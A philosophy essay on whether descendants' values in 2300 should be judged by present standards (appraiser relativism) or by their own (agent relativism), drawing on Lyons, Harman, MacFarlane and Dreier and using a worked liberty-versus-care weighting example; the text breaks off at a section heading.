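# Appraiser relativism and agent relativism in judging descendants' values

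## The question of whose standards count

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to some standard, meaning the norms or values by which a person or group judges what is right or good. Relativists disagree about whose standard counts. The disagreement matters mainly when the people judging and the people they judge have different ways of life. Suppose that people in the year 2300 live by values that people today reject, and that they have thought these values over and endorse them. Relativists then disagree about whether to judge those values by today's standards or by the standards of 2300.

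Appraiser relativism is the view that a moral judgement is true or false by the standard of the appraiser, the person or group making it. Someone alive today who calls the values of 2300 worse speaks truly if they are worse by today's standard, and someone in 2300 who calls today's values worse may speak just as truly. Agent relativism is the view that whether the people being judged, the agents, act rightly depends on their own standard, so today's disapproval has no bearing on whether anyone in 2300 does wrong. The June 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes appraiser relativism as the more common position.

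Many philosophers would answer that neither the appraiser's standards nor the descendants' own standards settle the matter. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, the philosopher David Wong calls the view that there is a single true or most justified morality universalism. A universalist need not favor present-day standards, since the people of 2300 might have grasped the one true morality when people today have not.

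The older puzzle is about societies that exist at the same time but have different customs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* retells a story from Herodotus in which the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what price would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, as a people called the Callatiae did. They said no price would. Darius then asked some Callatiae whether they would burn their fathers' bodies, as the Greeks did, and they were horrified. In the twentieth century, the anthropologist Franz Boas made it a rule of method to understand each society in its own terms, and in 1947 the American Anthropological Association submitted a statement to the United Nations Commission on Human Rights declaring that values are relative to the culture they come from.

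Descendants are a harder case than the Callatiae. The word covers any people or agents who succeed those alive now, whether or not they are anyone's biological children. Nobody today can consult the people of 2300 as Darius consulted both parties, and their standards will depend partly on what people do now. Value drift is change over time in the standards a population holds. It has many possible causes, and the term leaves open whether the change is a loss.

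### Descriptive, metaethical and normative relativism

Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that these disagreements are much more significant than the agreements. Critics reply that much apparent moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts. A culture may condemn homosexuality because its members believe that God will damn the sinner, and a more tolerant culture may differ from it only in its beliefs about God and damnation. Different circumstances can also make people who share a principle seem to disagree. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, points out that Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, though both are subject to one principle: drive on the side that law and custom designate. Some of what would shock a visitor to 2300 would probably be old values applied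 to different machines and diseases. Judging the values of 2300 raises a question about relativism only if the standards themselves differ. Anthropology can show that such differences have existed, but not that they will exist in 2300.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines metaethical relativism as the view that the truth or justification of a moral judgement is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group of persons, so "polygamy is morally wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Nearly everyone accepts that justification is relative in a weak sense, because people with different evidence can be justified in different beliefs, and the people of 2300 will certainly have evidence that nobody has now. Relativists usually make the stronger claim that the standards of justification themselves differ and that there is no rational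 basis for settling which is correct.

Wong defines relativism more broadly, as the view that there is no single true or most justified morality. This definition covers both the extreme view that any standard a group adopts is as good as any other and the moderate view he defends, that more than one morality is acceptable but some are not. *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the…* (2023) divides relativism into four claims: what morality requires depends on a system of moral norms; there are, or could be, several such systems; they give conflicting verdicts; and they are in some sense on a par. A person could accept all four and still not know whether to judge a polygamist by the polygamist's system or by the critic's.

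Normative relativism, in its most common sense, is the view that people should tolerate, and not interfere with, those with whom they have moral disagreements that reason can't resolve. Many people suppose that this follows from metaethical relativism, but most philosophers think it doesn't, because if a group's standard requires interference, then interference is right relative to that standard. Tolerance towards people living in 2300 would also be odd, because the only way to interfere with people not yet born is to shape the world, and perhaps the values, that they inherit.

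The label "normative relativism" is confusing because philosophers use it for different views. Sturgeon (1994) notes in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism* that Harman and the philosopher Richard Brandt use it for kinds of agent relativism, while Wong uses it for the doctrine of non-interference, which Sturgeon says he can't see as relativistic at all.

The dispute over whose standard counts is usually classified under metaethical relativism. Sepielli's *How Relativism Got Meta* instead treats relativism as a normative theory that competes with utilitarianism. Utilitarians think right and wrong depend on how much well-being an act produces, while relativists, on Sepielli's account, think they depend on what somebody thinks, whether the speaker, the agent or the appraiser. Harman had a similar worry about one of Brandt's formulas, which says that an act is wrong for a person if the principles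 of that person's society imply that it is. Harman thought this looked like a moral principle that might apply universally, and so perhaps not like relativism. The objection has some force against agent relativism, since "everyone ought to follow their own group's norms" is a rule one could address to the whole world. But whether the theory is metaethical or normative, answering the question about 2300 still requires saying whose norms to consult.

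### Lyons's two definitions

The philosopher David Lyons distinguished the two answers in a 1976 article in the journal *Ethics*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, “Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence”* state his definitions roughly as follows:

- **Agent's-group relativism:** an act is right exactly when it accords with the norms of the agent's group.
- **Appraiser's-group relativism:** a moral judgement is valid exactly when it accords with the norms of the appraiser's social group.

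In Lyons's example, Claudia has an abortion. Alice judges that she acted wrongly, and Barbara judges that she did not. Suppose also that the norms of Alice's group forbid abortion and those of Barbara's group permit it. The verdicts are then as follows.

| | Alice: "it was wrong" | Barbara: "it was not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Appraiser relativism | valid | valid |
| Agent relativism, if Claudia's group forbids abortion | valid | not valid |
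| Agent relativism, if Claudia's group permits abortion | not valid | valid |

Under appraiser relativism, neither Claudia's norms nor anything else about her group could change either verdict. Under agent relativism, Alice's and Barbara's norms are irrelevant, and one of the two women is mistaken. Alice may reach the correct answer by luck if she applies her own group's norms to Claudia and they happen to match the norms of Claudia's group.

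Quintelier, De Smet and Fessler (2013), in *The moral universalism-relativism debate*, add a second agent to the example. Susan, who is pro-choice, and Helen, who is pro-life, both have abortions. For an agent relativist, Susan's abortion is permissible and Helen's is not, whatever an appraiser thinks about abortion in general. So a pro-life appraiser ought to judge Susan's abortion permissible and a pro-choice appraiser ought to condemn Helen's, though neither would find this natural.

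The table also shows why Lyons thinks the charge of incoherence applies mainly to appraiser relativism. In that row, two seemingly contradictory judgements about the same act are both valid. Agent relativism seems to avoid this only if a single set of norms applies to Claudia, and people belong to more than one group. If her church forbids abortion and her profession permits it, agent relativists may also face conflicting valid judgements. Sturgeon notes that Lyons soon extends his discussion from the norms of groups to the norms of individuals. That only partly helps, because an individual can also hold conflicting norms. Harman remarks that a single agent typically accepts more than one morality, and gives the example of Antigone, caught between the city's law and her duty to her dead brother. The people of 2300 are also unlikely to be a single group with a single set of norms.

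### Why neither view entails the other

Accepting one kind of relativism doesn't settle whether to accept the other, as two of Harman's examples show. An existentialist might think that each person is subject only to the principles that person accepts, which is close to agent relativism. Yet the existentialist can deny that conflicting judgements about a particular person are ever both correct, since at most one of them is right given the principles that person accepts. An emotivist, who takes moral judgements to express attitudes, might accept that two people can reach opposite and equally correct judgements about one case, but still suppose that his own principles apply to everybody, including people who reject them.

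The conference paper *A ‘Parallel Arguments’ Response to Harman’s Case for Appraiser Relativism* describes a fuller case, a world that contains only preference utilitarians, Pentecostals who take morality to be God's command, and severe egoists who regard concern for a helpless victim as a weakness to overcome. Occasionally someone has the chance to defraud a pensioner of all her savings without being caught. Some of these would-be criminals could come to care about the victim and some could not. In either case, the utilitarians and the Pentecostals condemn the crime, and the egoists think it obligatory. If appraiser relativism is true, all of them are right. But none of their moralities makes the verdict depend on what the criminal is like, so agent relativism is false in that world.

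The paper's converse example is someone who believes that an act is wrong only if the agent could come to care about its consequences, and that anyone who disagrees is objectively mistaken. This person accepts agent relativism but rejects appraiser relativism.

The paper defines agent relativism by the agent's desires and concerns, whereas Lyons defines it by the norms of the agent's group. The argument also works with Lyons's definition. The first half can use three moralities that all ignore the criminal's group norms, and the second half needs only a person who believes it is simply true, and binding on everyone, that people ought to follow the norms of their own group.

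The two views still lead to the same verdicts when appraiser and agent share a standard, or when the appraiser's standard includes a norm of deference, such as "judge foreigners by their own customs". Someone today who applied that norm to the future would judge the people of 2300 by the values of 2300, but would still be an appraiser relativist, because the deference would come from today's standard. An appraiser without such a norm would owe the future no deference.

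Because the views are independent, an argument for one is not an argument for the other. Appraiser relativists usually start from moral disagreements that persist among rational people who listen to one another. Agent relativists usually start by asking how a person could have a duty that nothing in that person could ever move them to fulfil, which is the idea behind Harman's best-known arguments. If surveys found that ordinary people refuse to call two conflicting moral statements both true, that would count against appraiser relativism as an account of everyday moral thought but not against agent relativism, as Quintelier and colleagues observe.

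### A running example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Each way of life has a score from 0 to 10 on liberty (how free people are to live as they choose) and on care (how well they look after one another). A community's standard is a pair of weights, one for liberty and one for care. To judge a way of life by that standard, one multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

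The choice of liberty and care reflects a conflict central to Wong's case for relativism, between personal autonomy and rights on one side and relationship and community on the other. Wong grew up with this conflict. His Chinese American mother could not understand the American obsession with happiness and thought that responsibilities to others, above all to family, came first. Wong argues that each side in such a conflict can accept that the other's values are important and differ only in its priorities. Weights are a crude way to represent those priorities.

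| Group | What it values | How it lives |
|---|---|---|
| Present community | liberty 0.7, care 0.3 | liberty 8, care 4 |
| Descendants D | liberty 0.3, care 0.7 | liberty 4, care 8 |
| Descendants E | output only | liberty 1, care 1, output 9 |
| Descendants F | liberty 0.3, care 0.7 | liberty 7, care 2 |

All the groups accept the scores and disagree only about how to weigh them, so their dispute is not about facts. But the arithmetic depends on one contestable assumption, that some amount of care can always make up for a loss of liberty. People who believe in rights that no benefit can outweigh would reject it.

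Descendants D rank the present community's values in the opposite order and live accordingly. Descendants E value neither liberty nor care, but only output (the quantity of goods they produce), which no other group values. Their case raises the question of whether any standard at all will do. Descendants F profess the same values as D but don't live up to them. They have a good deal of liberty, which they rank low, and very little care, which they rank high.

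## Appraiser relativism: judging descendants by the judge's standards

The present community gives liberty a weight of 0.7 and care a weight of 0.3, so it scores its own way of life at 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 and that of Descendants D at 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2. Descendants D reverse these weights, so they score themselves at 6.8 and the present community at 5.2. Appraiser relativists think both judgments are true. A less comfortable result they must also accept is that a member of the present community should rank Descendants F, who value care highly but show very little of it, slightly above Descendants D, who live by their values, because Descendants F score 5.5 by the present weights. She can avoid this only if her own standard also gives weight to living up to one's values.

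### The case for the appraiser's standard

Someone who applied a standard she did not accept to the people of 2300 would not really be judging them. She could work out that Descendants D score 6.8 on D's weights without caring about the score, just as a lawyer can report what a foreign statute forbids without caring whether anyone obeys it. Many philosophers think that moral judgement is more closely connected to motivation than that. James Dreier's article *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990) starts from internalism, the thesis that accepting a moral judgement logically requires having a motivating reason. Dreier argues that the best explanation of this connection is a form of relativism on which the meaning of moral words ties them to the speaker's own outlook.

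This is a good reason to think that appraisers must use standards they accept, but a weaker reason to think that those standards make their judgements true. An astronomer can reason only from her own beliefs, yet nobody concludes that the distance to Mars depends on her. Relativists therefore need some reason to think that moral questions are different, and they usually point to disagreements in which neither side seems to have made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* explains that if honest, intelligent and well-informed people can't resolve a dispute, perhaps each side is right from its own point of view, and the disagreement is "faultless".

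Stojanovic's *Relativism* gives the example of Saskia, who learns in her fifth month of pregnancy that her child would be severely damaged and bound to suffer horribly. Some people are sure she ought to continue the pregnancy, others are sure she ought to end it, and many find neither answer obvious. A relativist can explain why the right answer is so hard to find by saying that there isn't one until somebody supplies a set of values. The present community and Descendants D are in a purer version of this position, because they agree on every score and can check each other's multiplication.

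People often accuse relativists' opponents of chauvinism, and *Assessment Sensitivity* (MacFarlane 2014) develops the accusation for judgements of taste. People call a food tasty when they like its flavor, and they don't hesitate even though they know that others like different foods. If tastiness were an objective property, each of them would be assuming, without evidence, that their own palate detects it better than other people's. By contrast, someone who sees green where everyone else reports red starts to wonder about the lighting or her eyes. The people of 2026 and the people of 2300 will all have learned their values from parents and neighbors, so a universalist who sides confidently with either group must explain why that group's upbringing was the reliable one.

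The argument is weaker for morality than for food. It is bizarre to say "I hate the taste of espresso, but I'm not sure whether it's tasty", but ordinary to say "I disapprove of assisted suicide, but I'm not sure that it's wrong". Moral disagreement does make many people hesitate. Stojanovic also notes that MacFarlane never laid out his theory for evaluative moral words such as "good" and "evil", but that other philosophers have.

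### Whether disagreement supports relativism

Harman, the best-known defender of moral relativism, rests much of his case for appraiser relativism on moral disagreement. *A ‘Parallel Arguments’ Response to Harman’s Case for Appraiser Relativism* reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. Moral diversity exists.
2. Some of it involves intractable disagreements.
3. Appraiser relativism is the best explanation of intractable disagreements.
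4. So appraiser relativism is true.

The paper objects to the third step. Harman describes how a relativist could account for moral diversity but, according to the paper, never argues that this account is better than its rivals. Intractable disagreements also occur where relativism has no appeal. Suppose John guesses that the population of Vancouver Island exactly a thousand years ago was odd, and Janice guesses that it was even. One of them is right, even though no surviving evidence could settle the question.

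A relativist may object that John and Janice could settle their dispute with a time machine, because the evidence did once exist, whereas the parties to a deep moral dispute could know all the facts and still disagree. The paper concludes that no factual dispute can meet this stricter condition, because people who disagree about a fact always lack at least one relevant fact, the answer. Relativists might take this as proof that values differ from facts, but the paper replies that they have assumed the difference. Moral disputes that look unresolvable may persist because the parties have overlooked a contradiction in their beliefs, lack information, find it hard to admit a mistake, or need more time. Even if some moral disputes were unresolvable in principle, we might naturally conclude that the moral truth is unknowable, like the population of the island. To reach relativism, one must also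 assume that moral truth depends on minds. The paper holds that these two assumptions together already imply appraiser relativism, so Harman's argument begs the question.

The objection shows that disagreement alone doesn't establish relativism. Its charge of begging the question is weaker, because the two assumptions don't quite entail relativism. Someone could accept that moral disputes are unresolvable and that morality depends on minds, yet conclude that such disputes have no correct answer, relative or otherwise. Relativists can also support the claim about minds independently, for instance with Dreier's argument about motivation. The island case also differs from the weights. Everyone knows that an odd number of people on the island would make John right, but it is much harder to say what would make 0.7 the correct weight for liberty, apart from somebody's caring about liberty that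 much. This seems to be the relativist's better argument, but it doesn't depend on disagreement about liberty.

The suggestion that a dispute may need more time matters particularly for descendants. If Descendants D reached their weights through experiences and arguments that would also persuade people today, the present community's dispute with them was never intractable.

### One sentence, uttered now and assessed in 2300

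Suppose Nora, a member of the present community, says, "The way of life of Descendants D is worse than that of the present community." In 2300, Tomas, one of Descendants D, finds her remark in an archive. The sentence contains neither "ours" nor "theirs", so any change in its truth must come from the word "worse". Appraiser relativists agree that the truth of her remark depends on a standard, but they disagree about how.

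Contextualists compare moral words with words like "I" and "here". *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* (Dreier 2009) calls this view indexical relativism. The word "I" always refers to whoever is speaking, so its reference changes with the speaker. Likewise, on the contextualist view, "worse" always means worse by the speaker's moral standard. Nora's standard uses the weights 0.7 and 0.3, so she has stated that Descendants D score lower than the present community on those weights. They do, by 5.2 to 6.8, and this will still be a fact in 2300. Tomas can check the sums and agree that Nora spoke truly. If he uttered the same sentence, he would be stating that Descendants D score lower on the weights 0.3 and 0.7, which is false. He can therefore say without contradicting himself, "What Nora said is true, and our way of life is not worse."

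The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers commonly attribute contextualism to both Harman and Dreier. Stojanovic disagrees about Harman, who said his relativism was not a theory of what people mean by their moral judgements. She reads him as claiming only that there is no single true morality.

Truth relativists, such as Max Kölbel and MacFarlane, hold that Nora and Tomas would be making the same claim if they uttered the sentence, and that this claim is true or false only relative to a standard. Stojanovic compares this to time. Suppose "a man has landed on the Moon" expresses a claim that doesn't mention a date. The claim is true if evaluated now and false if evaluated at 1926. Likewise, Nora's claim is true on her weights and false on Tomas's. MacFarlane holds that a remark should be evaluated by the weights of the person considering it, whom he calls the assessor.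 So Nora's remark is true as Nora assesses it and false as Tomas assesses it, and Tomas should say that what Nora said is false.

One could also hold that two speakers make the same claim but that each assertion should be judged by the standard of the person who made it. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, remarks that this may look like a decent approximation to the ordinary person's idea of relativism, since it allows for "your truth" and "my truth". MacFarlane calls it nonindexical contextualism and does not count it as relativism, but the difference from his own view is surprisingly hard to state. According to *Truth-Relativism, Norm-Relativism and Assertion*, Kölbel proposes that it is a mistake to assert what isn't true from one's own perspective. MacFarlane accepts a similar rule but points out that it can't distinguish the two theories. Anyone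 who makes an assertion is also assessing it at that moment, so both theories permit exactly the same assertions.

MacFarlane distinguishes relativism from nonindexical contextualism by when speakers must retract what they said. At ten, Joey loves fish sticks and says they are tasty, but at twenty he can't stand them. MacFarlane's Retraction Rule requires speakers to retract an earlier assertion if it is untrue as they now assess it, so Joey must retract his. A nonindexical contextualist agrees that the grown-up Joey should call what he said false, but sees no need for a retraction, because the assertion met the standard he had when he made it. Similarly, someone who said "it is noon" at noon need not retract it an hour later, even though the claim is no longer true.

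Now suppose that Nora converts in middle age and adopts the weights of Descendants D. The theories differ over her earlier remark.

| | What Nora originally claimed | What the converted Nora should think of the claim | Must she take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | Descendants D score lower on the weights 0.7 and 0.3 | true | no |
| Nonindexical contextualism | Descendants D live worse | false | no |
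| Truth relativism (MacFarlane) | Descendants D live worse | false | yes |

Truth relativism best fits how converts talk. People who change their minds about something important usually say "I was wrong" and withdraw what they said, rather than saying that their old opinion was true and remains true. But converts often blame themselves too, and MacFarlane says explicitly that retracting a claim is not admitting fault. If you say that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch and then hear that he has broken his leg, you take it back, though you did nothing wrong in saying it. Someone who once defended slavery and now abhors it does not see her earlier remarks as blameless. A truth relativist can reply that she is also judging that it was bad of her to hold such values, and that this further moral judgement is true by her new standard.

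It is harder to accept that the reason for the conversion makes no difference. If propaganda or a drug had given Nora the weights of Descendants D, her old claim would be just as untrue by her new standards, and the Retraction Rule would require her to withdraw it. People in 2026 might well refuse to be bound by a rule that could make them withdraw their claims after any later change in their values, whatever caused it.

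The rule has a more basic limitation for distant descendants, because only Nora can retract her assertion and she will be dead. MacFarlane considers a separate Rejection Rule, which would permit people to reject others' assertions that are untrue as they assess them. He isn't opposed to it, but he doesn't use it in the book because he thinks it clearer that people perform acts of retraction than that they perform acts of rejection. So when the speaker and the assessor live centuries apart, truth relativism and its nearest rival may impose the same obligations on everyone, except perhaps an institution, such as a church, that made a declaration in 2026 and still exists in 2300.

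### "If we held their values, we would approve"

Future values are not right by our current standard just because we would approve of them if we held them, though people sometimes defend them that way. Nora gives liberty a weight of 0.7, so she scores Descendants D at 5.2. She would score them at 6.8 if she gave liberty a weight of 0.3, but that doesn't change the score by the standard she holds. Dreier describes a possible world in which the earth has two moons. "The earth has two moons" would have been true there, but it isn't true. Stojanovic makes a similar point about time. If it is true in 3016 that there has been life on Mars, that doesn't mean anyone can now evaluate the claim at 3016.

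The same defense would work for Descendants E. If we valued nothing but output, we would approve of people who value nothing but output. The defense works for any set of values, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. An appraiser can use her present standard to judge a future in which she has a different one. Nora, for example, may dread a pill that would make her content to live like Descendants E, even if she is certain she would be grateful for it afterwards.

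If the appraiser's standard consists only of weights, appraiser relativism comes close to implying that every change in values is a loss. Suppose that two generations face the same options and that each chooses the way of life that scores highest by its own weights. Judged by the present weights, a choice made with different weights can be as good as the present generation's or worse, but not better. Appraisers with such a standard would have to think that no earlier or later generation had better values than theirs.

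Few people have a standard like that. Most also accept norms for revising their values, such as listening to the people an arrangement hurts, correcting factual mistakes, and distrusting convictions that serve their own interests. If Nora accepts these norms, they are part of the standard by which she judges. She could welcome a shift from 0.7 to 0.3 on liberty if it happened because people finally listened to the neglected elderly, and deplore the same shift if it happened because a government censored its critics.

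In his Cold Takes blog post *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky responds to readers who think that future moral changes will be random, and that people who see progress in the past are only judging it by today's standards. He uses "moral progress" to mean only the changes that his reader would regard as progress, for example because they result from better knowledge and reasoning. He gives the example of the growing acceptance of homosexuality, which he expects most of his readers to recognize as an improvement. He says only that he deeply disagrees with readers who consider even this change random.

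An appraiser relativist is in the same position. If a change satisfies Nora's own norms for revision, she can truly call it progress, but she has no argument to offer someone who doesn't share those norms. The reasoning is circular, as Karnofsky's critics complain. Still, not every change has to count as progress, since Nora's norms can also condemn the direction in which her own society is moving.

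### Standards as they are and as they would be after reflection

Karnofsky calls himself a "moral quasi-realist". He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares a great deal about what a future version of himself, who had learned and reflected more, would think of his choices. On Dreier's account of speaker relativism, "wrong" might refer either to what the speaker disapproves of or to what she would disapprove of under ideal conditions for thinking.

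The verdict on Descendants D can depend on whether we use the judge's actual or reflective standard. Let *w* be the weight on liberty, with the rest going to care. The present community then scores 4 + 4*w* and Descendants D score 8 − 4*w*, so the scores are equal when *w* is 0.5. Suppose that Nora now gives liberty 0.7 but would give it 0.4 after a long and careful education in what neglect does to people. Descendants D live worse by her actual standard, with 5.2 against 6.8, but better by her reflective standard, with 6.4 against 5.6. If reflective standards are the ones that count, Nora's claim that Descendants D live worse is false, though she is sincere and applies her current values correctly. Descendants E score 1 for any value of *w*, while the present community never scores below 4, so they would live worse however Nora balanced liberty and care.

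The reflective version has three advantages. It explains why people hesitate over moral judgements, since they cannot be certain what they would think after more reflection. It gives some protection against propaganda, whose influence would not normally survive full information. It also gives descendants' opinions limited authority. If the people of 2300 started from values like Nora's and changed them because they learned something, their conclusions are evidence of what she would conclude after more reflection, but their approval of their own values is little evidence of this if those values changed for other reasons.

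Sepielli thinks that relativists face a dilemma. If right and wrong depend on people's actual attitudes, relativism has very implausible consequences. If they depend on idealized attitudes, relativism no longer supplies a lawgiver for morality, because nobody has enacted the views of an ideal self that doesn't exist. Similarly, rent control isn't illegal just because a politician would oppose it under ideal conditions. Sepielli suspects that people class relativism as metaethical partly because it seems to supply a lawgiver. The dilemma should trouble relativists who think of morality as a kind of legislation, but it is less of a threat to someone like Karnofsky, who cares about his reflective views because he already thinks that his present ones may be mistaken.

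It is harder to say what counts as ideal reflection. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Lyons, the philosopher R. M. Hare thought that a person's principles are not arbitrary if she adopted them after considering all their consequences and the way of life they represent. Two people could both do this and reach different weights, and one person could reach different weights depending on whose stories she heard first. If there are several equally good ways for Nora to reflect, and only some of them take her below 0.5, her reflective standard gives no verdict on Descendants D. She has to rely partly on the values she already has to judge which kinds of reflection are good.

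### Incoherence and lost disagreement

Lyons argued that appraiser relativism is incoherent because it lets contradictory judgements both be valid. Hare's theory avoids this by making only justification relative. Two people with different evidence can be justified in making opposite forecasts about rain, and Nora and Tomas might similarly be justified in their opposite judgements. Lyons agrees that this is coherent but denies that it amounts to moral relativism, because one of the forecasts is still wrong. If Hare adds that moral judgements can't be objectively right or wrong, Lyons doubts that "justified" still means anything, since we normally call a belief justified when things look to the believer as they would if it were true.

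Lyons then considers the view that the appraiser's principles determine whether the judgement itself is valid, not just whether making it is. Suppose that Nora and Ruth both condemn the way of life of Descendants D, and that Nora's principles support the condemnation but Ruth's do not. The same judgement is then both valid and invalid, which Lyons regards as plainly incoherent. Truth relativists would reply that it is valid relative to Nora's principles and invalid relative to Ruth's. This is no more contradictory than a claim's being true at one date and false at another, and it seems contradictory only if one omits whose principles are in question. I think the reply works only if "true relative to Nora's principles" means more than "Nora's principles support it", which is why MacFarlane treats retraction so carefully.

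Contextualists avoid the contradiction because, on their view, Nora and Tomas are talking about different weights. But this means that Nora and Tomas no longer disagree. Dreier gives the example of two people who say "I live in Colorado" and "I do not live in Colorado", who don't disagree either. The philosopher Robert Streiffer, whose objections the "parallel arguments" paper collects, adds that contextualism also has trouble explaining agreement. If Smith says that stealing is immoral and Jones replies, "That's true, stealing is immoral", the contextualist must say that Jones has made two different claims, one about Smith's standard and one about his own.

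Wong has replied that people are used to arguing with members of their own culture, who mostly share their values, and so wrongly assume that every moral argument is of that kind. Streiffer points out that intractable disputes also occur within single societies and families. He also doubts that people would overgeneralize in this way. "Dogs dogs fight fight" sounds ungrammatical only until someone explains that it can mean that dogs that other dogs fight also fight. People who learn about very different moralities, however, still think that "stealing is wrong" and "stealing is not wrong" conflict.

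A contextualist might say that the generations disagree in attitude, as two friends do when one wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert. Lyons answered that moral attitudes rest on moral beliefs, so if the beliefs don't conflict, it is unclear why the attitudes should. That seems hasty, because the two friends can't both have their way even though they have no conflicting beliefs about films or music. But the friends are deciding how to spend one evening together, whereas Nora can influence how Tomas lives and he can't affect how she lived.

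Truth relativists claim to restore real disagreement, since Nora accepts the claim that Tomas rejects. Dreier doubts that this is enough, and one of his examples suggests why. Dolley Madison, wife of the fourth US president, could truly have said that the United States had never had a black president, and Dreier, writing in 2009, could truly say that it had one. If claims can change their truth value over time, she accepted a claim that he rejects, yet they don't disagree. Truth relativists need to explain how the case of Nora and Tomas differs from this one. MacFarlane's explanation again depends on retraction, because Madison would have had nothing to take back in 2009, while Nora would if she changed her mind. Relativists could instead accept that distant generations don't strictly disagree. The philosopher Carol Rovane thinks that relativism is about alternatives, bodies of moral truth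 that nobody can accept together, such as a traditional duty to defer to one's parents and an individualist's freedom from it.

### Chauvinism, and who "we" are

Judging the people of 2300 by present standards can look like chauvinism about one's own time. Appraiser relativists can reply that the arrangement is symmetrical, because Tomas may judge Nora by his standards just as she judges him by hers. Sepielli has a different objection. He says that whether Caligula's guards were right to kill him depends on the guards, Caligula and what Caligula would otherwise have done, and that it is strange to make it depend on the opinions of somebody two thousand years later.

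Part of this complaint rests on a confusion that relativists can clear up. Nora weighs liberty and care, not her own approval. By her standard, a way of life is worse because people in it are less free or less cared for. Her standard determines which features count. Sepielli would not be satisfied, since he objects to giving the appraiser's attitudes a role at any level of the explanation. The remaining dispute is whether it is worse if attitudes explain values or if they don't.

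The example has so far given the present community a single pair of weights, but real populations are divided. Suppose that half of the people alive now weigh liberty at 0.7 and half at 0.3. The second half already agree with Descendants D and disagree with the first half. If we average the two groups' weights, liberty and care each get 0.5, and both ways of life score exactly 6. "Descendants D live worse by our standards" is then false, though half the population would sincerely assert it. Averaging is only one possible rule, and people could disagree about which rule to use.

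MacFarlane raises a problem about taste that applies here. If "tasty" means tasty to the speaker, people are entitled to call food tasty when they like it, but they don't disagree with those who dislike it. If it means tasty to everyone in the conversation, they do disagree, but nobody is entitled to call a food tasty without knowing what the others like, and a speaker should withdraw the claim as soon as someone dissents. The same problem arises over who counts as "we". If the group is narrow, Nora has a definite standard, but what she says doesn't contradict what half of her contemporaries say. If it is broad, she has people to disagree with, but she would have to consult them before she could say anything about 2300. Truth relativists avoid the choice by letting each assessor use her own standard. On their view there are many present verdicts on Descendants D, so anyone who refers to the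 verdict of the present has to say whose it is.

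## Agent relativism: judging descendants by their own standards

Agent relativists judge the people of 2300 by the standards of 2300, so they don't need to decide whose standards represent the present. Suppose that each group in the running example could have adopted any of the four ways of life, and that nobody produces more than Descendants E. An agent relativist then compares how a group lives with the best it could have done by its own standard.

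| Group | Its way of life by present weights | Its way of life by its own standard | Best option by its own standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present community | 6.8 | 6.8 | its own way of life |
| Descendants D | 5.2 | 6.8 | its own way of life |
| Descendants E | 1 | 9 | its own way of life |
| Descendants F | 5.5 | 3.5 | the way of life of Descendants D (6.8) |

Only Descendants F go wrong. They give care a weight of 0.7 and could have lived as Descendants D do, but they neglect one another. Nora had to rank them slightly above Descendants D because of her weights, so here agent relativism gives the more natural verdict. It also implies that Descendants E do nothing wrong, because they care only about output. That is harder to accept, since they have hardly any freedom and hardly look after one another.

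### Harman's definition

Harman's 1978 account of what he called "normative moral relativism" is probably the most careful statement of the view. It holds, roughly, that different people can be subject to different moral demands, and not just because their situations differ, as they do when one person drives in England and another in France.

Harman wants a difference that no shared demand explains. He doesn't define it as a difference in ultimate demands, meaning demands that rest on no deeper ones, because a relativist might think that every demand rests on a deeper one. Nor does he define relativism as the view that no demand applies to everyone, because opponents of relativism can agree that infants are subject to no demands at all. He says instead that there can be two people, A and B, and a moral demand X, such that:

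1. A is subject to X.
2. B is not subject to X.
3. B is subject to some moral demands.
4. There is no demand Y to which both A and B are subject and which explains, given the differences in their situations, why A but not B is subject to X.

Condition 3 excludes infants, and condition 4 excludes Jack and Mary. Some demands could still apply to everybody. Harman also describes a stronger version, in which no single demand applies to everyone who is subject to demands.

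Suppose Nora ought never to confine adults for their own good, but Tomas, who lives in 2300, is under no such demand. If both are under a demand to keep sick people alive by whatever means work, and the diseases of 2300 require confinement, their case is like that of Jack and Mary. It fits Harman's definition only if no shared demand of this kind explains the difference.

### The derivation from two assumptions

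Harman's first assumption is that a moral demand applies to a person only if they accept it, meaning they intend to act on it, or fail to accept it only because of a nonmoral failing. These failings are ignorance of relevant facts, failure to reason something through, and mental defects such as irrationality, confusion or mental illness.

The second assumption is that there are two people, A and B, and a demand X such that A is subject to X, while B is subject to some moral demands but does not accept X. Neither of them accepts a further demand Y that would explain the difference. No such failing is the reason that B does not accept X or that neither accepts Y.

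Conditions 1 and 3 are simply part of the second assumption. Since B rejects X without any of the failings, X does not apply to B, by the first assumption, and this is condition 2. Since A and B both reject every candidate for Y without any of the failings, no such Y applies to either of them, and this gives condition 4. (It would be enough for one of them to reject Y, because condition 4 rules out only demands that apply to both.)

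The derivation is valid, so the dispute is about the assumptions. To support the second, Harman compares typical middle-class Americans, who accept a demand not to make animals suffer needlessly, with typical Hopi people, who, on Brandt's description, did not accept so strong a demand. Harman also thinks that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing for gain and are neither confused nor ill. He doesn't claim to prove this. He says that psychological theories support different conclusions, and that neither philosophy nor psychology has produced a strong case against the assumption. This support is modest, because to know that someone's rejection of a demand isn't due at all to ignorance, we would have to know everything relevant that they don't know. Nobody can check this for people who will live in 2300.

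Harman's account of reasoning suggests how such a difference could arise. He holds that people reason about what to do by making their intentions, beliefs and desires more coherent while changing them as little as possible. Nora starts with a weight of 0.7 on liberty and Tomas with 0.3, so each could reason without error and never reach the other's weights.

### Inner judgements and the beings from outer space

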